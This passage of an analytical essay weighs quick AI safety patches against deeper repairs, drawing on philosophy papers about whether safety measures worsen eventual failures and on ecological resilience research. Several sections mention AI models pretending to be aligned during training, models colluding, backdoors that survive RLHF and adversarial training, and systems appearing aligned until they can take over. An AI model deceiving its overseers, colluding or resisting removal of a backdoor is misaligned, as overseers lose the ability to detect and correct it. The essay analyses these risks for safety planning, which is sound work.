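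Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today: RLHF; RLAIF, in which an AI judges a model's answers against written principles; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgments train a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

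| Condition | Techniques it may defeat, in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI (debate unclear) |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
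| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and RLHF to five of them. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are costly enough that companies may not use them. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair because they share only one clear weakness in the table, dangerous generalisation. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and the two techniques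 may not work together.

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and a few of the ratings are doubtful. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they rate it as prone to neither. They also expect representation engineering to work on systems of any capability, which seems optimistic. And two techniques that share a vulnerability won't necessarily fail together every time, so the table doesn't give the percentages needed for the arithmetic above.

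The broad conclusion has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and training against adversarial prompts together failed to remove it. A developer whose patches all rely on further training should therefore not count them as separate safeguards. A monitor outside the model or a limit on who can use it may add more protection. Dung and Mai left such measures out of their comparison but consider them promising because they work so differently.

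### When it makes sense to wait

Still, developers need not repay every debt immediately. Sculley and colleagues note that developers often have sound strategic reasons to take on debt. Later tools may be better or cheaper, and a developer who waits may learn more about which repair she needs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a root-cause fix would take 100 hours today. Each month, new features built on top of the patch make the fix 5% harder, while better tools make it 8% easier. After a year it would take

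100 × (1.05 × 0.92)¹² ≈ 66 hours

If the tools made the repair only 3% easier each month, it would take about 125 hours. AI agents already design and test repairs for a few dollars an hour, so faster improvement is plausible for many faults. A good patch also makes waiting more reasonable, because it reduces the harm in the meantime.

But a company that saves 34 hours by waiting a year may expose other people to a year of extra risk, which its calculation leaves out. The argument for waiting also assumes the company will still be able to make the repair later. That assumption is reasonable for sycophancy in a chatbot, which OpenAI could retrain, but much less so for a fault that could cause irreversible harm before anyone fixed it.

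### What a developer would have to record

A developer can't compare the downsides of waiting with those of acting unless she has written both down. The card below is an invented example for an email assistant. It includes the claims, evidence and decisions that Wallich and Douglas want on a debt card, along with entries for downsides that grow over time and common causes of failure.

| Entry | Invented example |
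|---|---|
| Safety claim | The assistant ignores instructions hidden in emails |
| Evidence | 4 failures in 1,000 test emails, version 2.1, March |
| The evidence expires if | The model gets further training or can open attachments |
| Patch in place | A filter that scans incoming emails |
| Postponed repair | Retrain the model to tell instructions from data |
| Estimated cost | 300–600 hours now, 500–1,500 in a year |
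| Possible common cause | The filter and the monitor use the same base model |
| Decision | Head of product approved the release; repair due in September |

The team should also log the hours it spends on patches and on deeper repairs, since managers who see only the number of patches will miss the early stages of a capability trap. It should run the same attacks against each safeguard separately and record which attacks get past several. Safeguards that each fail against 10% of attacks might all fail together on 0.1% of attacks, or on 5%. In a test of 100 attacks, a joint failure rate of 0.1% would usually produce no joint failures, while a rate of 5% would produce about five.

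A test for joint failures works only if the common cause affects some attacks and not others. Many of Dung and Mai's conditions concern the model as a whole. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is pretending to be aligned, and that the pretence would defeat every safeguard. The tests may still show no joint failures. The developer then has no failure rate to enter, so she has to record the possibility as a judgment and give her reasons.

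People also have to fill in the cards honestly. Engineers at one firm that Repenning and Sterman studied called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because each of them hid known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first. If managers used a register to punish teams for their debts, the teams would probably hide them too.

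## The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

The patches examined so far do harm because they have a flaw or because people respond to them badly. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that a safety measure can also do harm when it works as intended. If an AI system is bound to fail eventually, a measure that postpones the failure gives the system time to become more powerful, so the failure does more damage. They present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and leave readers to decide which premise to give up. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in July 2025.

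### The doomed climber

The example for this argument is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her. A bystander who is sure of all this shouldn't hand over the chalk.

In the AI version, power takes the place of height, and a safety measure takes the place of chalk. Cappelen and colleagues first state the argument with certainty throughout, then relax it to allow for luck. The climber might land on spikes or on pillows, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one, but on average it is still worse. The relaxed version, which they call non-deterministic, has four premises:

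1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will happen.
2. Getting Worse: the greater AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse the world can expect to fare.
3. Comparison: AI's expected power at its first failure is greater with the safety measure than without it.
4. Common Decency: nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Getting Worse and Comparison together imply that the safety measure makes things worse in expectation, and Common Decency then rules it out. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think other definitions would also work. The sycophancy episode of 2025 and the security incidents of 2026 fall far short of that threshold.

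The paper exempts sterilising surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists, names on hospital medicines and locking the front door from the argument. A sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't help anyone commit larger burglaries. A footnote acknowledges that aviation is less clear-cut, because checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and therefore to deadlier crashes. The paper's answer is that the benefits of mass air travel considerably outweigh the occasional crash. That is reasonable, but it makes the exemption depend on weighing benefits against losses, and a defender of AI safety could ask for the same treatment.

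Many AI patches probably qualify for the exemption too. Stopping a chatbot from praising bad business ideas, for example, does little to make the next model more powerful. But RLHF is more like chalk if, as Trammell suggests, it made companies bolder. The paper doesn't sort AI safety techniques in this way, and its authors say it is often unclear how their categories apply to current work.

### A model with growing damage

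Expected loss depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. A measure that postpones failure tends to increase the average damage, but it may also reduce the chance that a failure ever happens. Certain Failure sets that chance at 100%, so only the change in damage affects the expected loss.

In an invented model, an AI system has a probability h of failing in any given year. A failure would do 1.5 units of damage in the first year and 2.25 in the second, and the damage keeps growing 1.5 times a year. Only the first failure counts. If the danger never ends, adding up all the years gives

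expected damage = 1.5 × h / (1 − 1.5 × (1 − h)), when h is greater than 1/3

With h at 50%, the expected damage is 3 units. A safety measure that cuts h to 40% raises the expected damage to 6 units, which is consistent with the climber argument. When h is one third or less, the expected damage is infinite, because the damage grows at least as fast as the chance of reaching it shrinks.

Now suppose that the danger ends after a fixed number of years, perhaps because researchers find a root-cause fix.

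| Invented example: expected damage | Ends after 3 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 7 years | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 50% | 1.73 | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 3 |
| h = 40% | 1.63 | 2.06 | 2.81 | 3.13 | 6 |
| h = 10% | 0.63 | 0.99 | 2.17 | 3.07 | No limit |

If the danger ends after three years, cutting h from 50% to 10% reduces the expected damage from 1.73 to 0.63 units. A failure that does happen is still worse on average (2.31 units with the measure, 1.98 without), so the Comparison premise holds. The measure is worthwhile anyway because it lowers the chance of any failure from 87.5% to 27.1%. The size of the reduction in h also matters. Cutting h from 50% to 40% does slightly more harm than good if the danger lasts four years, while cutting it to 10% is still worthwhile if the danger lasts six.

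Nobody knows when, or whether, the danger from AI will end. Suppose instead that after each year without a failure there is a probability s that it ends for good. In this version, reducing h lowers the expected damage whenever

1.5 × (1 − s) < 1

This requires s to be greater than one third, whatever the value of h. If damage grew by only 10% a year, s would only have to be greater than about 9%. The argument therefore has some force when AI is advancing quickly and a lasting solution is far off, but much less when progress is slow.

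The argument also loses force if there is a limit to the damage AI can do. Once a system is powerful enough to do the worst possible damage, further delay can't make a failure worse, so any chance that the danger will end makes a safety measure worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such a limit would confine their argument to systems too weak to reach it. They doubt that the limit exists, since a system might enslave and torture people instead of killing them.

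### Can safety improve faster than danger?

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into Optimism, Holism and Mitigation. Optimists reject Certain Failure. They have to believe that safety can improve faster than danger grows, because if disasters only became less frequent, the wait for the next one would be longer and it would be worse when it came.

The paper gives three reasons to doubt this. The first, bottlenecking, is that every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a device that cuts the power, which limits how reliable it can be. The second, the perfection barrier, is that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. Similarly, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Causing damage requires no such precision. The third, equilibrium fluctuation,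 applies to the hope that powerful AI will help make AI safe. Even if AI's capacities for protection and harm are evenly matched on average, its capacity for harm will sometimes be greater, and one such period could be enough for a disaster.

Bottlenecking doesn't make failure certain over any period that a developer is likely to plan for. If fallible people and devices left a 0.1% chance of failure each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure would be about 5% over 50 years and 63% over a thousand. If the yearly chance started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of ever failing would be only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues would presumably reply that bottlenecks must stop the halving at some point. That is probably true, but if the yearly chance were low by then, there would still be a long time to find a better solution.

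The perfection barrier is more persuasive, because it explains why protection might fall behind as AI becomes more powerful. But the dartboard is only an analogy, and some safety measures need little precision. A company can decide not to build a system, or not to connect it to a power grid, without controlling every detail of its behaviour.

Equilibrium fluctuation shows that a good average isn't enough. But it is also a problem without the safety measure, and harm would then presumably get ahead sooner and more often. It is a reason to leave the measure out only if the resulting early disasters are smaller and somehow prevent the later ones.

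### Why count only the first failure?

Holists accept that a safety measure may make the first failure worse, but they think it is a mistake to judge the measure by that failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a challenge to the Comparison premise. It seems more like a challenge to Getting Worse, because a Holist can accept the claim about AI's power at the first failure and still deny that this power determines how well the world does overall.

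The paper's example supports the Holists. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but is clearly right. Likewise, if an AI catastrophe is unavoidable, preventing smaller disasters before it still saves lives.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that one disaster may affect the chance or timing of another. Destroying the village might prompt the town to improve its security. A safe-looking AI industry might attract more funding and so bring the catastrophe forward. In the terrorist example, sacrificing the village would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of the attack on the town by more than 6.7 percentage points, or the chance of both later attacks by more than about half a point. A weak connection could therefore be enough, but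 someone would still have to show that it exists.

They also point out that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent system might ignore humanity. This is sensible, and it doesn't contradict Certain Failure, which concerns an event that kills 10,000 people, not human extinction. But it weakens their case, because if people can still avoid the final catastrophe, a safety measure might help them do so. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the effect of safety measures in such a scenario is complicated.

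Another kind of Holist believes that people learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. A climber who breaks her ankle has to rethink her methods. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if giving her chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This answer fails because, if she is going to climb again, the height of her first fall doesn't determine how badly she gets hurt in total. Suppose AI development in the invented model continues after every failure. Over three years, the total expected damage is 3.6 units when h is 50% and 0.7 when it is 10%. Over any number of years, a lower h means less damage. Withholding the chalk makes sense only if an early fall would make her give up or climb more carefully.

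Holists can also appeal to the benefits AI brings before it fails. In the version of the model with no end date, cutting h from 50% to 40% postpones the first failure by half a year on average and adds 3 units of damage. If each extra year of AI brought more than 6 units of benefit, the delay would be worth the added damage, even though failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues object that such benefits are highly speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That is a good reason not to gamble humanity's survival on those benefits, but leaving out a safety measure in the hope of an early, mild disaster is also a gamble.

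### Softening the fall

Mitigation means accepting that safety measures will eventually fail and limiting the damage when they do. Mitigators reject Getting Worse because a more powerful AI needn't do more damage when it fails if people have limited the consequences. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals when an AI system is about to infect someone, unless it encourages faster development. For the largest disasters, they expect mitigation to run into the same three problems as prevention. They add that undoing damage is harder than preventing it. For example, it is easy to make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock but cancelling them takes very fine control, and nobody can bring back the dead.

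The paper also argues that mitigation could raise the expected damage by spreading the possible dates of failure more widely, even if the average date stays the same, because late failures are so much worse than early ones. In the invented model, a failure certain to come in year three does about 3.4 units of damage, while an equal chance of failure in year one or year five does 4.5 on average. The mathematics is correct, but the paper gives no reason to expect mitigation to spread the dates in this way. In this example, a measure that also reduced the damage by more than about a quarter would still be a net gain.

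The most useful part of this exchange is Cappelen and colleagues' concession that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea. Handles would make climbing easier, so the climber would get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

Some AI safeguards, such as limiting which systems an AI agent can reach, prevent some failures and contain the rest. In the model with no end date, a measure that cuts h from 50% to 40% does more good than harm if it also reduces the damage from each failure by more than half. Developers who take the climber argument seriously should therefore favour measures that both make failures rarer and limit the damage.

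### Pauses and the choice of baseline

Few philosophers seem to have replied to the paper in print. In early 2026, the University of Hong Kong's record of the journal article listed no citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. But an obvious objection is that a pause in AI development is a safety measure that doesn't help the climber get any higher.

Suppose developers in the invented model stop making AI more powerful after the first year. A failure then does 1.5 units of damage whenever it happens, even if the danger never ends, compared with an expected 3 units without the pause. Patches that cut h from 50% to 10% then postpone the first failure from year two to year ten on average, without making it worse.

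The Comparison premise is therefore false for a pause, or for any limit on capability that holds. Cappelen and colleagues might well agree, since they suggest that taking their argument seriously could lead to bans on some AI research, restrictions on hardware or a shift away from certain kinds of safety work. The argument is much more plausible against safety measures that let AI keep getting more powerful than against AI safety in general.

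The argument also depends on what would happen without the measure. Kirk-Giannini discusses this question in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replying to a different argument by Inchul Yum. Yum argues that aligning AI is likely to make the world less safe because malicious people will find aligned AI easier to use, and weighs good outcomes, such as better cancer detection, against bad ones, such as more surveillance. Kirk-Giannini objects that many of these outcomes would happen anyway, so the right approach is to compare the chance of a safe outcome with an alignment strategy to the chance under some baseline without it. The comparison must also include every important outcome, and Yum's list omits the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent.

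The climber argument does compare the two cases, but its example makes going without the safety measure look attractive. The climber without chalk has a minor fall, and nothing worse follows. But an AI company without a patch might have a small disaster, apologise and carry on building more powerful systems, and so still face the large disaster.

### Do small accidents prevent large ones?

Cappelen and Hawthorne returned to this question with another philosopher, Simon Goldstein, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which describes four ways humanity might survive AI over thousands of years. Building extremely powerful AI might be too difficult, or humanity might ban it. If people do build it, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries. The risk of destruction, which here includes near-extinction and the loss of human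 autonomy, is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success given that the previous ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%.

Accidents matter because they could lead to a ban. They might convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival governments and companies an obvious point at which to agree to stop. If an accident raised the chance of a ban by ten percentage points (an invented figure), the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5% in the more hopeful case and from 66% to 58% in the other.

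Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use what they call the Crucial Scenario to illustrate the downside of preventing accidents. An AI system is capable of destroying a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing happens, nobody intervenes in AI development. Some years later, a more powerful system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity.

They expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban, and the reverse is true of large ones. The third condition matters most for patches, because a company that quickly fixes the fault behind an accident makes the accident look avoidable and gives people less reason to question the technology as a whole.

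The historical evidence is mixed. *AI Survival Stories* credits the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships, and says that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured no one. The paper doesn't examine other possible reasons, such as cost. By contrast, car accidents kill more than a million people a year, yet cars keep getting bigger. The paper accepts that none of its successful examples has restrained a technology for anything like a thousand years.

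The climber argument is in some tension with *AI Survival Stories*, an earlier paper by Cappelen and Hawthorne (with Dever). The argument works only if a mild early failure stops people from climbing, or at least slows them down. But *AI Survival Stories* calls it "somewhat naive" to expect a serious failure to end all climbing when a mild one would not. By its reasoning, small accidents are the least likely to stop or slow climbers.

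The later paper proposes accident leveraging, which means working to ensure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban on potentially dangerous research. It doesn't recommend letting accidents happen, and it acknowledges that preventing a particular accident may have a negligible effect on the chance of a ban while sparing people the harm.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that allowing accidents in order to win support for a ban would be ethical or effective. They question whether it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. People who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and after a near-existential one it might be too late to act. There may also be no warning if AI systems appear aligned until they are powerful enough to take over. Campaigners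 who have done nothing to prevent an accident will have little credibility when they cite it in support of a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred would prefer to build that support by drawing on anger over jobs lost to automation.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics* (December 2025) that leveraging an accident doesn't mean causing it, or allowing it in any morally relevant sense. They want to put more resources into turning accidents into effective policy. This answers much of the ethical objection, but it makes the proposal less radical. If leveraging only means making good use of accidents that happen anyway, it is compatible with developers patching every failure they find. In the original paper they went further, suggesting that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents to licensing AI before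 release, partly because licensing would prevent more accidents. They concede in a footnote to the reply that leveraging may raise the probability of accidents.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, raises the more basic problem that some dangers produce no useful accidents until very late. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually held less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. AI could create a similar weakness as it spreads through the economy, government and the military. Vredenburgh also argues that a regulator who deliberately keeps safety rules loose in the hope of an accident treats the victims merely as a means. A regulator who keeps them loose for other reasons avoids that charge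 but leaves humanity's survival to luck.

Even a clear warning may not change what developers do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that failures can make the public less willing to accept further deployment. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which a disaster harms the winner and the loser equally, so an accident that makes everyone expect a worse disaster has little effect on whether it is better to lead or to follow. If each company believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the accident can even speed up the race. In this model, accidents help only if they lead to something that changes the payoffs, such as liability for damage. The pauses of 2026 show that incidents can lead to some restraint without a change in the law, but most of those pauses were short.

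Preventing a small accident could still make a large one more likely. In a hypothetical example, an accident would do 10 units of damage, and the expected loss from a later catastrophe is 1,000 units. If the accident has more than a 1% chance of producing a ban that removes the later risk, preventing the accident does more harm than good. But Sterri and Skjelbred point out that work on minor accidents also gives insight into preventing catastrophic ones. If that insight reduced the later loss by 1%, the break-even chance of a ban would be 2%. Nobody can measure either effect this precisely. In practice, protecting the people an accident would hurt matters much more than the speculative benefits of letting it happen.

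Developers can also learn from simulated failures without waiting for real ones. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks adopted after the financial crisis, which estimate how well banks would withstand a sudden shock. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could create controlled scenarios that would be convincing warnings. It also argues that after a real emergency, people would need to adopt robust solutions instead of "shallow, local patches". Anthropic's simulated replicas of its 2026 incidents are an early example of a controlled scenario, since they reproduced severe misconduct without harming anyone.

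## How resilience research treats short-term and long-term protection

Ecologists asked whether preventing small disturbances leads to larger ones long before anyone asked this about AI. Their work grew into resilience research, which now also covers engineering, disaster planning and cities. Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances that people foresaw, while resilience is the ability to absorb, recover from and adapt to disturbances, including unforeseen ones. A patch usually adds robustness, because it addresses a failure people have already seen. Resilience researchers have tried to explain how added robustness can reduce resilience.

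### Returning quickly and surviving change

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling drew the basic distinction between stability and resilience in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). He defined stability as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used "resilience" for a system's ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships between its parts, such as predators and their prey.

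Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that kills mature balsam firs in eastern Canada. It is normally very rare, but when the firs are mature and there are several unusually dry years in a row, it multiplies faster than its predators can control it. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks the firs crowd out the spruce and birch, and each outbreak reverses this, so all three kinds of tree survive. Holling called the forest highly unstable and argued that its instability made it resilient.

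In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) gave the two properties their names. If a system is pictured as a ball in a valley, engineering resilience is mainly how fast the ball rolls back after a push, and ecological resilience is how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the ridge into the next valley.

A change can help a system recover faster from small disturbances while reducing the largest disturbance it can survive. In an invented example, a system recovers half of its remaining distance to normal each year, and collapses if pushed more than 10 units away. A manager alters it so that it recovers 80% a year but collapses beyond 6 units. After a push of 5 units, it now takes two years instead of four to get within half a unit of normal. But a push of 8 units, which it used to survive, now makes it collapse. If no push in the manager's records was larger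 than 6 units, the manager will see only an improvement. The US Geological Survey's *Ecological resilience* (2016) similarly notes that it is often obvious that a real system has passed its limit, but hard to predict when one will.

In African grasslands, ranching raised short-term productivity but made the land more vulnerable to drought. Wild herds used to graze the land in short, intense bursts. Some grasses had deep roots and withstood both grazing and drought, while others grew faster and attracted more grazing but suffered in droughts. The bursts of grazing held back the faster-growing grasses, so both kinds survived. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density, which let the fast-growing grasses take over. The land became more productive for a while, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could then turn it into shrubland, and removing the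 cattle might not bring the grass back.

How much a fast recovery helps depends on the state the system returns to. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback was fast, but it restored a version that was already too sycophantic.

### Command and control

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, turned cases like the grasslands into a general thesis. Together with Holling's own account from the same year, it gives this causal sequence:

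1. A natural fluctuation, such as an insect outbreak, causes losses, and an agency sets out to control it.
2. The control works, and production becomes steadier.
3. Businesses invest on the assumption that it will go on working, while the agency concentrates on efficiency and pays less attention to the wider system.
4. Without the fluctuation, the ecosystem becomes more uniform and can absorb less.
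5. A shock that it would once have absorbed causes a crisis.

Holling and Meffe don't think more control can solve the problem. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the important kinds and ranges of natural variation. They trace the mistake of relying on control to the assumption that the problem is well defined, fairly simple and roughly linear, which they consider false of most of nature.

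The Canadian province of New Brunswick went through most of this sequence. From the 1950s, forest managers sprayed insecticide from aircraft to control the budworm. This kept more trees alive, and companies invested heavily in pulp mills. But a moderate infestation persisted and spread, slowly weakening the mature trees, while higher oil prices made spraying more expensive. In the late 1970s a forest inventory showed that the existing mills would run short of wood, as computer models had predicted. A new law then reorganised licensing and forest management, and Holling considered the result the clearest case he knew of a region learning from such crises.

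A count of the trees forced the province to change before the forest collapsed. Collapse, the last step of the sequence, is therefore avoidable if somebody measures the slow decline and others believe the measurement.

Holling also looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which thrive despite controlling their temperature tightly. He compared the ranges of body temperature that animals can survive, which were about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water, where temperatures vary less, and 20 for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that reducing variation "inevitably" reduces resilience in the controlled part of the system. That conclusion is too strong, because he compared only three groups and they differ in many other ways. His explanation of why warm-blooded animals still do well is more useful. They have five mechanisms for controlling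 temperature, none of them very efficient, that work in different ways and over overlapping ranges. They also continue to sense small changes, whereas the agencies in his other cases had lost touch with what they were managing.

The evidence for the thesis is mostly case studies, many chosen because something went wrong, so it can't show how often successful control ends badly. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, also complains that even the best-known proponents of the thesis have stated it inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test. He tries to fix this by breaking the thesis down into separate causal paths.

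Some of these steps apply to AI better than others. The fourth requires a disturbance that was doing something useful, as grazing did for the deep-rooted grasses, and it is hard to see what sycophancy was keeping in balance. The third applies more easily, because a company can come to depend on a patched model and stop watching it closely. Small failures may also keep safety staff in practice, but drills can do that too.

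### Highly optimized tolerance

In the grasslands, resilience declined over years, but the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle showed that a design can be fragile from the first day. They introduced their theory in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). Their best-known illustration is a model of forest fires.

The forest is a square grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The owner wants as many trees as possible left after an average fire. If she plants at random, she does best by filling about 59% of the cells. Beyond that, most of the trees join into one connected mass, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. If she knows where sparks usually land, she can arrange the empty cells as firebreaks, with small plots where sparks are common and large ones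 where they are rare. She can then plant far more densely and still lose little in a typical fire. But a spark in an unexpected place, or a gap in a firebreak, can cause a very large plot to burn.

A simpler, invented version shows the size of the trade-off. A forest has 60 trees on its west side and 60 on its east, and the owner can afford enough firebreaks for eight plots. She expects 90% of sparks to land in the west. Four plots on each side would hold 15 trees each, so every fire would burn 15 trees. If she makes six plots in the west and two in the east, a western fire burns 10 trees and an eastern one burns 30, and

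expected loss = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees

No other division into eight plots does better. The table shows what happens if she is wrong about the sparks.

| Invented example: share of sparks in the west | Four plots on each side | Six in the west, two in the east |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as expected | 15 | 12 |
| 75% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 15 | 28 |

The tuned design is better as long as at least three-quarters of the sparks land in the west, so moderate errors don't matter much. Similarly, a patch tuned to the failures that users report most often is a good choice until the pattern of use changes a lot.

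The trade-off also depends on a fixed budget. If the owner could afford four more plots in the east, every fire would burn 10 trees wherever it started, and she would be better off in every row of the table. A patch therefore creates this kind of fragility only if it takes effort or attention away from protection against something else, which may not happen if the developer hires more people to write it.

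### Resilience of what, for whom and until when

Carlson and Doyle's owner gained what ecologists call specified resilience. In 2001 Stephen Carpenter, Brian Walker and colleagues urged researchers to ask "resilience of what to what?" In *Resilience Thinking* (2010), Carl Folke and colleagues, including Carpenter and Walker, called the answer specified resilience. A chatbot's resistance to known jailbreaks is an example. General resilience covers all kinds of shocks, including new ones. Folke and colleagues warned that concentrating on specified resilience can reduce general resilience, and cited highly optimized tolerance in support.

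General resilience is hard to measure because nobody can list the shocks in advance. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter et al., 2012) lists conditions that seem to favour it, such as diversity, reserves, monitoring, trust and a modular structure. An AI developer could reasonably want these too. But keeping some staff free for emergencies doesn't raise any benchmark score, so a company can easily cut this reserve in favour of another patch.

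The safety engineer David Woods made finer distinctions in *Four Concepts for Resilience* (2015). People use the word, he found, for

- rebound, or getting back to normal after a shock;
- robustness, or handling a wider range of known disturbances;
- graceful extensibility, or stretching to cope when a surprise goes beyond what a system was built for;
- sustained adaptability, or remaining able to adapt over long periods as conditions change.

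Woods thought rebound and robustness were less useful concepts than the others. Rebound depends on abilities the system had before the shock, so those abilities need explaining. And making a system more robust to some disturbances leaves it open to others, as with the forest plots. An AI company can rebound by rolling back a system and make it more robust by patching it. The third concept covers what happens when neither a rollback nor a patch is ready, for example whether someone on duty has the authority and skill to shut off a misbehaving agent at 3 a.m.

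Researchers who study cities have dealt most directly with time. Lorenzo Chelleri and colleagues, in *Resilience Trade-offs* (2015), associate recovery with the short term, adaptation with the medium term and transformation with the long term. They warn that resilience at one scale or over one period can come at the expense of resilience at another. A city that rebuilds houses on the same flood plain recovers quickly but may eventually have to move them.

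In *Defining Urban Resilience* (2016), Sara Meerow, Joshua Newell and Melissa Stults reviewed 25 definitions, which differed on points including how quickly a city should act and whether it should return to its earlier state. Their own definition includes returning quickly to "desired functions" and transforming systems that limit the ability to adapt later. Because someone has to decide which functions are desired, they recommend asking whose resilience is at stake, to what, when, where and why. The "when" includes whether planners are thinking of present or future generations. The "whose" question also applies to OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o, which served the users who missed it but not those who were vulnerable to flattery.

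Critics have long complained that "resilience" has too many meanings to guide choices. In *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience* (2007), Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax accepted that the term's vagueness helps people from different fields talk to each other, but argued that it hinders scientific progress and that ecologists need a narrower, measurable definition. The vagueness goes back at least to Holling's 1973 paper. In *Resilience Redounding*, an introduction to that paper, Savage argues that the paper's genius lies in exposing tensions between the ideas it drew on rather than reconciling them.

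The criticism is fair. A company can defend a quick patch as resilience because it restores service, and its critics can also cite resilience to demand a long delay. Meerow and colleagues' questions at least make the disagreement visible, but they don't settle it. If a measure helps this year's users but endangers users in 2035, calling one outcome more resilient adds nothing to a direct estimate of the harms to each group.

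### Resilience proposals for AI

Several authors have applied these ideas to AI. They support their programmes with arguments and analogies, but have not yet offered experiments showing that their proposals work.

In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) borrow the term "antifragile" from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for things that get better when exposed to shocks. They use "resilience" only for bouncing back, a narrower meaning than Holling's. They want developers to keep stress-testing AI systems after release, in simulations or on a small scale, and to learn from each failure.

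Their formal definition starts from the difference between the best policy for the real world and the policy that looks best given what the AI community currently believes:

gap = real value of the best policy − real value of the policy that looks best

A system is antifragile if the average gap falls over time and fragile if it rises. Suppose one system has gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4 over four years (invented figures), so its running average falls from 10 to 7. Another has gaps of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, so its average rises from 2 to 2.75. The first counts as antifragile and the second as fragile, even though the second was safer every year. The definition also doesn't require shocks to have caused the improvement, so ordinary patching would count as antifragile if it worked well enough. Nobody can calculate the gap directly, because that would require knowing the best policy for the real world.

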